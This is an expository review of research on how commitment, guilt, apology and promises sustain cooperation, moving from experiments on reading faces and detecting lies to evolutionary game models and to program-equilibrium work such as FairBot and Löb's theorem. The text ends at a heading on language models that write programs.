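
Reed and colleagues studied players' facial expressions as they promised to cooperate. Those who smiled more were more likely to keep their promise than those who showed contempt. These expressions are the kind of involuntary sign that Frank proposed, but the players already knew about the game and may have decided what to do, so contempt could reveal a plan to cheat this particular partner rather than a general lack of conscience.

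### Judging by appearance

A photograph or video made before anyone knows about the game can't reveal an intention to cheat in it. If people can still predict behaviour from it, they must be reading something more lasting. Detlef Fetchenhauer and colleagues reported in 2010 that observers who watched 20-second clips of people filmed in an unrelated situation could estimate better than chance how those people had shared money with a stranger.

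The evidence from still photographs conflicts. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues published five trust-game studies in 2013 and concluded that people can detect trustworthiness from faces without effort and regardless of their intelligence. Accuracy fell when the pictures included hair and clothing, apparently because people then relied more on conscious judgement. But when Bastian Jaeger and colleagues repeated the test in 2022, the trust decisions of 131 students and the predictions of another 266 were unrelated to how trustworthy the people in the pictures had been, whether or not the pictures showed hair and clothing.

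Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, found something worse for Frank's theory. In their experiments, students sat in two groups in full view of each other and did not talk. They first played five games with partners they couldn't identify, which measured their general tendency to cooperate. They then chose partners in several ways. In one round they picked in turn, so that popular partners went early:

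| Cooperation in the first five games | Picked in the first half (first set, 132 students) | Picked in the first half (second set, 102 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 56% | 62% |
| Once or twice | 38% | 20% |
| Three times or more | 19% | 21% |

Students also tended to bid more for defectors when they had to buy the right to play with someone. Those who had never cooperated in the first five games rarely did so later, so bidding more for them was a mistake. If people generally chose partners this way, being seen would put sincere people at a disadvantage.

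Myagkov and Orbell infer that defectors are better at persuading others than others are at seeing through them. But it is hard to explain how anyone could persuade others without speaking, and they leave this open. The students may instead have chosen people who looked attractive or confident. About three quarters of the students never cooperated in the first five games, possibly because some were taking a course that covered game theory. That left only 27 frequent cooperators across both sets. The pattern appeared in both sets, but Myagkov and Orbell give no significance tests, and the experiment needs repeating with people who cooperate more often.

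In 2018, Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues tested whether people can recognise anger. They photographed the responders in an ultimatum game before telling them they would play it. Other people then saw pairs of these photographs, each showing one responder who had refused a low offer and one who had accepted it, and picked out the refuser about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing. Videos taken during the game also showed that responders who got angry at a low offer were more likely to refuse it. Since the photographs were taken before the game, the faces must have carried some information about a lasting tendency, though not much.

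### Detecting lies

There is much more research on lie detection, though it concerns momentary intentions to deceive. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people, without special training or equipment, judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They believed 61 percent of true statements and 53 percent of lies.

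Most of these experiments involve lies that matter little to the liar. In 2012, Michèle Belot and colleagues tested whether people do better when more is at stake, using a television show in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for prize money. After watching, people rated cooperators as only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate, on average, than defectors. They correctly expected more cooperation from contestants who made a promise without being asked, which suggests that they learned from what contestants chose to say as well as from how they looked.

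### Arguing from behaviour

Akdeniz and van Veelen instead use people's behaviour as evidence that evolution made commitment possible. They think researchers studying human cooperation have spent too long asking why people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and would rather ask why people don't follow backward induction in games where one player moves after the other.

Part of their case is that simpler motives can't explain both behaviours. A general wish to help others would explain why trustees return money but not why responders refuse low offers, and a general wish to harm others would explain only the refusals. Both behaviours make sense if people's preferences depend on how others have treated them. James Cox found in 2004 that trustees gave back more when a trustor had chosen to send them money than when they received the same amount without the trustor having any choice.

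Commitment could also explain why people care so much about sincerity in their friends. Akdeniz and van Veelen imagine two friends who each have 3 if they are lucky and 0 if they are not. If only one is lucky, he can share so that both end up with 2, which leaves him worse off at that point. But if each has an even chance of being lucky, two friends who will certainly share average 1.75, while two who won't average 1.50. It therefore helps to find a friend who truly cares, and to be one if others can tell. People say "you would have done the same for me" even to friends who have never had the chance, which Akdeniz and van Veelen see as a sign that people value the disposition as well as past favours.

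They also compare humans with other apes. Members of human hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related as members of chimpanzee or gorilla groups, and humans don't meet the same partners more often than those apes do. Kinship and repeated dealings alone therefore can't explain why humans cooperate more. Keith Jensen and colleagues reported in 2007 that chimpanzees playing the ultimatum game, unlike humans, accept almost any offer above zero.

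Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that humans differ from other animals because they play different games. People plan ahead and divide up work, so one person often has to act first and risk being taken advantage of. Language lets people make promises. People can also work out what others want and will do, and without this ability threats and promises would be useless. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer who can't imagine the responder's anger has no reason to offer more.

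### Does this answer the weak results?

Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that selection can favour commitment even if people don't read each other well, as long as commitment sometimes brings a better offer. They cite the photographs of angry responders, from an experiment that van Veelen helped to run. They also expect a constant struggle between committed people, those who fake commitment, and those trying to tell them apart. We would expect detection to be weak during such a struggle.

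But "sometimes" has to be often enough to cover the losses. Suppose responders divide 4 euros with proposers who read faces about as well as those observers did, and so offer 2 euros to angry responders 10 percentage points more often than to accommodating ones. All other offers are 1 euro, which only angry responders refuse:

| Accommodating responders offered 2 | Angry responders offered 2 | Accommodating responders' average | Angry responders' average |
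|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 85% | 95% | 1.85 | 1.90 |

Anger benefits the responder only if proposers already offer 2 euros to more than 80 percent of accommodating responders. People's ability to read one another is therefore too weak to have made fair offers normal, though it could help to preserve anger where they already are.

The comparison with apes rules out explanations that apply equally to every ape, but several others remain. Language lets people tell each other who has cheated, so humans may keep promises to protect their reputations. Groups of humans can also enforce customs in ways that other apes can't. Someone used to guarding a reputation or following enforced customs might return money in a laboratory out of habit, as Binmore proposed.

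Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that people adjust quite accurately to how likely a game is to continue, so they should be able to recognise a game that happens only once. They add that an agent could easily exploit single meetings by cheating first and cooperating only if the game continued. This is a good objection to the claim that people can't tell single games from repeated ones, but it doesn't show that people can read one another, because guilt that evolved to protect a reputation could still operate when no reputation is at stake.

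Accuracy with strangers may also be the wrong measure. Early humans probably chose most of their partners from people they had known for years, and would have had far more evidence than a photograph or a ten-minute conversation provides. The few results about acquaintances conflict. In Brosig's experiment, acquaintances predicted each other's decisions perfectly. In the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues, they were right 70 percent of the time, when chance would have given 74.5 percent. Both groups were very small. A larger test would also have to separate what friends can see in each other from what they remember of past conduct.

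## Guilt, apology and open promises, 2013 to 2026

Strangers judge each other's dispositions only slightly better than chance, but they can also watch what others do. Someone who feels guilty may apologise and make amends. A dependable person may agree to help without asking what it will involve, and someone who means to keep a promise can agree in advance to pay compensation for breaking it. Cheats can copy all of these behaviours, so modellers have asked when copying them would leave a cheat worse off than being honest would.

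### Guilt before and after a wrong

Evolutionary models deal with behaviour rather than feelings, so O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, asks when selection would favour the behaviour that guilt causes. People tend to avoid wrongdoing that they expect to feel guilty about. Those who feel guilty apologise, give gifts, accept punishment and sometimes punish themselves. Others often treat them more leniently.

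Guilt that prevents a wrong can benefit people whose neighbours reciprocate or punish. A hunter who would feel guilty about keeping all his meat shares it, receives meat later and avoids punishment. Guilt can also keep people cooperating on a joint project. In the stag hunt game, two hunters get 3 points each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hares always gets 2, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hunting stag is the better choice if the partner does the same more than two thirds of the time. In a group that reliable, a hunter tempted by a passing hare does better if guilt keeps him hunting stag.

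Nobody has to see the guilt in either case, because the others respond to what the hunter does. But this doesn't explain why he would share when nobody could find out. A hunter who shared only when others might notice would do better still, like the trustee who cheats only on his last deal.

### What makes an apology credible

Guilt after a wrong is harder to explain, because it comes too late to prevent the harm. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, suggest that it can repair a relationship after a mistake. In their model, pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0. Suppose that another round follows with probability 0.95, so that a game lasts 20 rounds on average, and that players do the opposite of what they intend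 1% of the time.

Players using the grim trigger strategy cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for the rest of the game. A single slip ends their cooperation, so two of them earn only about 35 each in an average game. Guilt-prone players use the same strategy, but they apologise after a slip and forgive a partner who apologises. If apologies are free, two guilt-prone players earn almost 40 each.

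Fakers can exploit forgiveness by defecting in every round and apologising each time. Making apologies burdensome can deter them, as O'Connor illustrates with Bob, who earns one cupcake a day in a cupcake factory and steals an extra one. He offers to clean the whole factory to show that he is sorry. This is worth doing if he means to keep his job honestly for years, but not if he only wants the chance to steal another cupcake.

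The table applies this to the repeated game. An apology costs both types the same. Guilt-prone players always believe each other, but they believe a faker only with some probability, and once they disbelieve him both sides defect for the rest of the game. Each figure is what a player earns in an average game with a guilt-prone partner:

| Cost of an apology | Guilt-prone player | Faker, always believed | Faker, believed 95% of the time | Faker, believed 90% of the time |
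|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.8 | 59.4 | 40.4 | 33.8 |
| 0.4 | 39.7 | 51.5 | 36.3 | 31.1 |
| 1.2 | 39.6 | 35.6 | 28.2 | 25.6 |

In this repeated game, an apology that lowers both types' payoffs equally gives the sincere an advantage, because a guilt-prone player apologises once in a hundred rounds and a faker apologises in almost every round. A sign of sincerity that lowered both payoffs equally gave no such advantage in the single trust game. Cheating a cooperator earns a faker 1 more than cooperating would, so an apology that lowers his payoff by more than 1 makes faking unprofitable even if his partner always believes him. If his partner sometimes detects the faking, a much smaller reduction is enough, because one failed apology ends a relationship that would have lasted another 19 rounds on average.

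In short relationships, an apology can deter fakers and still be worthwhile for honest players only within a narrow range. If another round followed only half the time, a faker believed 90 percent of the time would lose by faking only if apologizing lowered their payoff by more than 0.9. But the cooperation the apology restored would be worth only about 1 to an honest player. After the last deal, an apology can't show anything about future conduct because the players won't deal with each other again.

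Rosenstock and O'Connor also simulated populations that began as random mixtures of guilt-prone players, fakers, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Every population ended up either all guilt-prone or all defecting. When fakers succeeded 95 percent of the time, populations became guilt-prone most often if apologizing reduced a player's payoff by 0.4. When fakers succeeded 90 percent of the time, the best reduction was 0.2. When fakers were less convincing than that, any reduction made a guilt-prone population less likely, because it hurt guilt-prone players unnecessarily. Increasing the reduction for fakers alone always made a guilt-prone population more likely. Fakers could face a larger reduction if people demand more amends from someone who doesn't seem genuine.

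In Rosenstock and O’Connor's model, players who fake apologies never take over for good, because plain defectors earn more by not apologising. But a few guilt-prone newcomers can't invade a population of defectors. The model also assumes that the same players both apologise and forgive. Rosenstock and O’Connor compare this to the secret handshake and leave open how the two habits became linked.

Public self-punishment could deter imitation more directly. In *Guilt*, the blogger Yvain imagines a lawyer with an angel on his shoulder that gives him an electric shock whenever he swindles a client. Clients trust him, so a rival glues a plastic angel to her own shoulder and wins just as much business. Then the first lawyer overcharges someone and whips himself in the town square. The rival could copy this too, but if she had to whip herself after every swindle, she would do better to stop swindling.

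Yvain uses the same idea to explain why survivors of a disaster feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Suppose a man would gain 10 by killing his brother, but would lose 50 if people suspected him of it. If everyone knows that he loses 20 in misery whenever a brother dies, they can see that he had no motive for the killing, because the misery outweighs the gain. He is still better off than if he were suspected. If this is right, people should feel guiltier when they stood to inherit or when there were no witnesses. Yvain knew of no test of either prediction.

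### Is guilt good for the guilty?

Deem and Ramsey (2016), in *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, object that Frank's theory leaves out much of the harm that guilt does to the person who feels it. Guilt causes distress and leads people to confess to offences that others might never have discovered. In mock trials, jurors are more likely to convict a defendant who shows guilt. Real courts often give remorseful offenders lighter sentences, so showing guilt can help someone caught in the act but may be disastrous when there is little evidence against them.

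Psychopaths feel little or no guilt, and they are more likely than other prisoners to reoffend. Yet Deem and Ramsey cite a 2009 study by Stephen Porter and colleagues in which psychopaths were better at obtaining conditional release, probably because guilt didn't interfere with their appeals. This finding is a problem for any theory that relies on others recognising real remorse. It is weaker evidence about everyday life, where people can watch how an offender behaves after apologising instead of having to decide after a hearing.

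Guilt is also a complex emotion. Children develop it late, around or after the time they can take responsibility for their actions, judge them by a standard and feel concern for others. Deem and Ramsey ask why selection would produce something so complex merely to reinforce older emotions that already support cooperation.

They suggest that guilt may have evolved partly because it benefited groups. Before people kept track of reputations, a guilt-prone person would have gained little by behaving well, but a group of such people might have prospered. If guilt is that old, competition between groups more likely explains it, but if it evolved more recently, benefits to individuals could be enough. Evidence from other primates doesn't settle its age. Subordinate male macaques that have mated while the dominant male was away behave submissively when he returns, but they may just be afraid of him.

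These objections count against the idea that guilt benefits people whenever they feel it, but Frank's argument requires only that it benefit them on average. In the apology model, if confessing never harmed the person who confessed, a confession would be weak evidence, so some of the harm that Deem and Ramsey describe may be what makes guilt convincing. That doesn't explain guilt so severe that it ruins the person who feels it.

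### Guilt that checks the other side first

Ramsey and Deem (2022) made empathy central to their account of guilt. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) modelled the related question of whether guilt should depend on what the other party feels. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by b, which is 2 or 4. Guilt-prone agents defect in the first round, lose some payoff if they feel guilty, and may then switch to cooperation. Non-social guilt follows any defection, while social guilt arises only if the partner feels guilty too, and finding this out also lowers the agent's payoff.

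An agent with non-social guilt is easy to exploit. If it plays ten rounds against a defector who feels no guilt, it repents after the first round and cooperates for the other nine. An agent with social guilt avoids this by checking whether its partner also feels guilt. In a population where everyone does, the checking is wasted, so agents who skip it spread. Defectors who feel no guilt then exploit those agents and replace them, after which social guilt can return.

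If an agent pays g for feeling guilty and s for checking, social guilt has the advantage over unfeeling defection, when the two are equally common, if

g + 11s < 9(b − 1).

When b is 2 and s is 0.1, the level of guilt, g, must be below 7.9. It must also be at least slightly above 1, the cost of cooperating, because otherwise agents who feel guilty but keep defecting do better than those who reform. No level of guilt meets both conditions if the cost of checking is more than about 0.7.

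What survives also depends on who meets whom:

| Population | Guilt that checks | Guilt that doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, all of whom meet each other | Survives if checking is cheap, and does best when guilt costs about as much as cooperating | Dies out |
| 900 agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours | Dominates when b is 2, checking costs at most 0.1 and guilt costs roughly 1 to 8 | Can survive if checking is expensive and guilt moderately so |
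| 1,000 agents in a network where a few have many links | Thrives if checking is cheap, even when guilt is very expensive | Common at all the costs tested when b is 4 |

On a network, agents play with their neighbours and copy the successful ones, so guilt-prone agents form clusters. Agents inside a cluster rarely meet defectors who feel no guilt, so they don't need to check whether their partners feel it. Cooperators get the same protection when they interact mostly with each other.

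However, defectors who feel no guilt never fake it in this model, and every agent who shows guilt loses some payoff. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore show when it is worth checking for guilt that nobody can fake. Fakers like those in Rosenstock and O'Connor's work would make the checks less reliable.

### Cooperating without looking

A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper seems more dependable than one who first asks how many pages it has. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with the envelope game. In each round, the first player receives an envelope containing the amount she could gain by defecting. She may look inside before deciding whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, then ends the relationship or lets it continue. If it continues, another round follows with probability w.

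If the first player cooperates, the first player earns *a* and the second earns *b*. If the first player defects, the first player earns a low amount *c₁* with probability *p* or a high amount *c₂* with probability 1 − *p*, and the second player is harmed. Both *c₁* and *c₂* are greater than *a*. The harm is so large that the second player would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

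Suppose a and b are both 1 and w is 0.8. Lasting cooperation is then worth a/(1 − w) = 5 to each player. The envelope has an 80% chance of containing 2 and a 20% chance of containing 12. The second player loses 10 from a defection.

If the second player reacts only to defections, the first player will look. She cooperates when she finds 2 and defects when she finds 12, which earns her 8.9 on average and costs her partner 3.3. For cooperation to survive while she looks, it must be worth at least as much as the largest temptation:

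a/(1 − w) ≥ c₂.

Here that fails, since 5 is less than 12. But the second player can instead end the relationship as soon as she looks. Her best alternative to cooperating is then to defect straight away and take whatever is in the envelope, so cooperation has to be worth only as much as the average temptation:

a/(1 − w) ≥ pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂.

The average is 4, so she does best to cooperate without looking. She gives up an occasional 12 because a partner who can't be sure she will cooperate in those rounds would not stay for the others.

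If there is even a small chance that the first player will look, her partner does better to pay attention to whether she does. Someone who looks and then cooperates this time may still defect when the envelope contains 12, so the second player has a reason to leave. The arrangement is therefore subgame perfect. Hoffman and colleagues found that it also emerges without anyone reasoning about it in simulations where successful strategies spread, although populations could instead settle into always defecting and always leaving.

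Frank's theory assumes people can see that someone in love will still be faithful tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that people can't secretly look at the temptations. They think this is more realistic because gathering information often leaves traces, such as a question or a pause. Someone who suggests a prenuptial agreement, for example, shows that they have thought about divorce.

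The assumption can still fail, since many temptations arise in private. If the first player in the example looks secretly, she earns more than 5 unless her partner catches her at least 44 percent of the time. Her partner therefore has to notice whether she looked, instead of judging her disposition. That is often easier, but cheats still gain by learning to hide that they looked.

In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments on helping. In one, people could choose whether to find out the exact cost of helping before they decided. In the other, the experimenters measured how long people spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they had decided. Others trusted these people more than those who calculated first and then helped, and they were in fact more trustworthy. So helping without calculating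 was still evidence of trustworthiness, even though some people evidently did it because they had an audience.

Hoffman and colleagues cite a related study in which people judged someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitation more favourably than someone who hesitated first. They extend the argument to anger, which they describe as punishing without looking. They also warn that refusing to weigh consequences can do harm. Someone who supports a ban on euthanasia without considering the harm it causes may earn trust, while the rest of society suffers that harm.

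### Promises with compensation

A promise can also be credible because the person making it would lose something by breaking it, as in Schelling's bet. Since 2012 The Anh Han and colleagues have modelled agents who propose such agreements to each other. In the usual design, described in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020), the proposer gives up some payoff to set up an agreement, the other player accepts or refuses, and anyone who accepts and then breaks the agreement compensates the partner who kept it.

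We can see how this works with Frank's payoffs, where two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector earns 6 from a cooperator, who gets 0. Setting up an agreement costs 0.5, which two proposers share equally on average. Proposers cooperate under an agreement and defect if the other player refuses one. They may meet refusers, who always defect, or fake committers, who accept and then defect. They may also meet free riders, who keep agreements but never pay to propose one, and defect otherwise. If the compensation is k, the payoffs are:

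| Other player | What it earns from a proposer | What the proposer earns from it | What it earns from its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Refuser | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fake committer | 6 − k | k − 0.5 | 2 |
| Free rider | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |

Proposers can invade a population of refusers because they lose nothing to refusers and earn 3.75 from each other. Fake committers can invade a population of proposers if the compensation, k, is too small. When k is 1, a fake committer earns 5 from each proposer, who is left with 0.5. When k is 3, the fake committer earns only 3, less than the 3.75 that proposers earn from each other, and the cheated proposer still gets 2.5.

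Free riders are harder to keep out because they save the setup cost of 0.5 and break no promise. But two free riders defect against each other, since neither proposes an agreement. The population settles at about 86 percent proposers, and 98 percent of pairs still cooperate. If the setup cost rises to 1, proposers make up only two thirds of the population. Proposers can exclude free riders entirely by insisting that whoever accepts an agreement bears half of the setup cost. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that sharing the cost this way increases cooperation.

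Han also reports that agreements bring more cooperation than plain costly punishment when the payoff lost in arranging them is small relative to the benefits of cooperation. The example suggests one reason, which is that a lone punisher among defectors gets nothing from cooperating and then loses payoff by punishing, while a lone proposer earns as much as everyone else. Agreements can also limit who is sanctioned, since only people who accepted one owe compensation. Ogbo and colleagues note that an earlier model of this kind overcame the problem of antisocial punishment.

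Han's group found a similar advantage in a model of companies racing to develop AI. Penalizing all unsafe development reduced harm but also discouraged risks worth taking. When the penalties applied only to companies that had voluntarily promised to be safe, unsafe development fell where it was harmful and beneficial innovation continued.

Sometimes an agreement also has to settle who gets what. Ogbo and colleagues modelled two firms that do best by choosing different technologies, although both want the more profitable one. If the more profitable technology earns 4, the other earns 2, and an agreement costs 0.2 to set up, a firm that proposes to take the better one can offer its rival 0.9, which leaves each with 2.9. Fake committers are less of a threat here because a firm that breaks the agreement ends up competing with its rival for the same market.

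All these results assume that defaulters pay compensation. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a promise was broken and collect the payment, though neither side needs to know anything about the other's disposition.

### Promises that cost nothing to break

Without enforcement, people may make promises more readily and keep them less. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled agents who could agree to a joint commitment and then cooperate, defect or leave. Each agent received 1 if both cooperated, 0 if both defected, and a fixed amount in between if either left. Being able to leave made agents slightly more willing to commit. But once committing reduced an agent's payoff even slightly, cooperation almost disappeared and most agents left. The option to stay out had helped punishers return in the public goods game, but this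 model had no punishment.

Song and Han then added an institution that rewarded agents who kept their commitments. A strict rule rewarded only those who cooperated, while a flexible rule also rewarded those who left. When leaving was worth 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to make cooperation widespread under either rule.

The flexible rule let agents commit, leave at once and still collect the reward, which the strict rule withheld from agents who left. If leaving is worth 0.5, the reward is 0.5 and committing subtracts 0.1, an agent who does this is guaranteed 0.9 under the flexible rule but only 0.4 under the strict one. The strict rule therefore produced more cooperation. The flexible rule left agents better off overall when leaving was valuable and the budget for rewards was small, because they didn't have to stay in a game they would rather have left to get the reward. Under both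 rules, commitments could reduce payoffs so much that the population ended up with a net loss even though most agents cooperated.

A promise may have some effect even if nobody rewards or enforces it. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, let agents announce that they would cooperate before playing a single round. The announcement was free and didn't bind them. A strategy specified whether to make the announcement, whether to cooperate with partners who made it, and whether to cooperate with partners who stayed silent, which gives eight possible strategies. Conditional and deceptive strategies had a small amount deducted from their payoffs for the extra reasoning they required.

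When all agents could meet each other, defectors usually took over, as they did with Robson's free handshake. On a grid where agents met only their neighbours, cooperation often survived through a cycle. Agents who cooperate only with those who promise could spread among silent defectors. Unconditional cooperators then replaced them because they lost no payoff to reasoning. "Suspicious" cooperators came next. They stay silent, exploit anyone who promises and cooperate with others who are silent. Silent defectors then exploited them, and the cycle began again.

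An earlier version of the model by the same group had only four strategies and no suspicious cooperators. With all eight strategies, cooperation survived at about twice the level of temptation. The suspicious cooperators helped because they replaced unconditional cooperators and were open to invasion by silent defectors, who were in turn vulnerable to agents who relied on promises.

False promisers did the most damage when defection was more tempting and reasoning carried a moderate payoff penalty. They exploited agents who trusted promises, but silent defectors then replaced them because silence avoided the penalty for deception. When the penalty for reasoning was somewhat larger, the false promisers died out while agents who cooperated only with promisers survived, and cooperation recovered. When it was larger still, those agents disappeared too and cooperation collapsed.

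## Programs that read each other, 2004 to 2026

A promise needs no enforcement if the other party can read the program that will carry it out. Game theorists study this case by letting each player submit a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses an action. This makes the players fully transparent to each other, like the agents Gauthier imagined. But if each program begins by running the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes.

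### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) avoided this circle by treating programs as files, which a computer can compare. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's file is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. With Frank's payoffs, two players who submit it earn 4 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other program defects and the player who switched earns at most 2, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the same program in the 1980s.

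The players cooperate in a single game with no reputation at stake, but only if their files match exactly. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs will defect if their code differs by one irrelevant comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example in which the files would differ. Two charitable funds, each run by an AI, have $10,000 each to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If neither cares about the other town's streets, each gets a value of 40,000 when both give to global warming and 30,000 when both clean streets. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to global warming gets 50,000. Each fund's program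 may need code specific to its own causes, in which case the two files won't match even if both funds want to cooperate.

The paper is a research agenda for the game theory of advanced AI. It begins with repeated games and verifiable disarmament, which also make sense for people, then covers playing against copies of oneself and reading other players' code, which seem far-fetched for people but may suit software.

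### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a program whose choice depends on what its opponent will do rather than on the wording of the opponent's code. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, these axioms also allow proofs about what a program will do and about which statements have proofs.

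FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, since the proof that its opponent will cooperate is very short. It defects against an unconditional defector, because a false statement can't be proved if the axioms are sound. For the same reason, no opponent can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to leave them stuck. Critch says that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists heard a version of this puzzle without hints, and all of them gave the wrong answer at first. The bots cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that, for any statement S, if the axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", they also prove S itself.

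Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument has four steps:

1. FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will. Its opponent here is FairBot, so if S has a proof, S is true.
2. Step 1 follows from the code alone, so the axioms prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove S.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

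The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true", and suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the axioms also prove that L has one, and together with L this gives a proof of S. By the theorem's assumption about S, S is then true. So if L has a proof, S is true, which is the statement L. The axioms can reproduce this reasoning, so L has a proof, and so does S.

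The two FairBots don't need to be copies. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". If A is provable, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, A is true if B is provable. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make "A and B" true, so by Löb's theorem, as before, both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that this works for programs written in different languages, and even for some that use different axioms.

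FairBot has the weakness that Danielson found in the constrained maximizer, which is that it earns only 4 from an unconditional cooperator when it could earn 6. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which adds a second condition: it must also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. The table shows what each program earns with Frank's payoffs:

| Program | From its exact copy | From FairBot | From an unconditional cooperator | From an unconditional defector |
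|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| FairBot | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Danielson's reciprocal cooperator needed information about how its partner would treat somebody else. Barasz and colleagues proved that this requirement is unavoidable within the family of programs they study. If a program's choice depends only on how its opponent would treat it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with unconditional cooperators.

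They defend exploiting these cooperators by comparing them to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital but reliably doesn't, and nobody would reward it by infecting their friends. They admit the example is facetious, and it works partly because nobody minds harming a virus.

### Short proofs and simulations

The original FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch gave it a limit of k characters per proof and proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two such programs defect if k is too small for them to prove anything, but cooperate once k is large enough. The programs can differ, provided that each one's proof limit increases with the length of its opponent's code.

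In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved an open problem about how this version of FairBot plays against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. In their system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so their proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and the mirror image would defect, which is impossible because nothing can exploit FairBot. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates.

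Two programs that each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect also end up defecting against each other. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists once the limit on proof length is high enough. Two programs that instead require proof of the other's cooperation before cooperating do cooperate.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced proof with simulation. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 1 percent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation can start another, but every run has a 1 percent chance of cooperating without simulating anything. The chain therefore ends after 100 runs on average, and every earlier run copies the cooperation. An unconditional defector gets an average payoff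 of only 2.04 against this program, so a player gains nothing by switching to defection.

### Partial similarity

Most agents will know much less about each other than programs that can read each other's code. In 2023 Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied games in which each program receives only a single number measuring how similar the two programs are, and uses it to set its probability of cooperating.

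Conitzer and Oesterheld explain why similarity between AI systems might matter. Two systems trained in the same way on similar data will probably make the same choice. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating with such a near-copy, because cooperating is evidence that the other will too. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither system's choice affects the other's.

We can avoid this dispute by looking at the people who submit the programs. Suppose two programs cooperate only with similar programs, and one player replaces hers with a defector. If the score reveals the change with probability s, she earns 6(1 − s) + 2s = 6 − 4s on average. If s is above one half, this is less than the 4 she earned before.

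The score therefore has to change when behaviour does. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If programs are only partly visible, and both players can always substitute one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the only stable outcomes without randomisation are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much programs need to know about their opponents in order to cooperate, using eight short programs that included FairBot with a proof limit. Each program received a signal giving the probability that its opponent was each of the eight. It cooperated if the combined probability of the programs it was willing to cooperate with exceeded a threshold, which they call its caution. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47 percent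 of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48 percent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

| Caution | Uncertainty a signal about behaviour must remove | Uncertainty a signal about code must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The trust game also had a threshold, at an observability of 2/3, above which sincere trustees took over. But this one is sharp only under an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reach full cooperation when observability is high, but there is no single threshold.

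### Language models that write the programs

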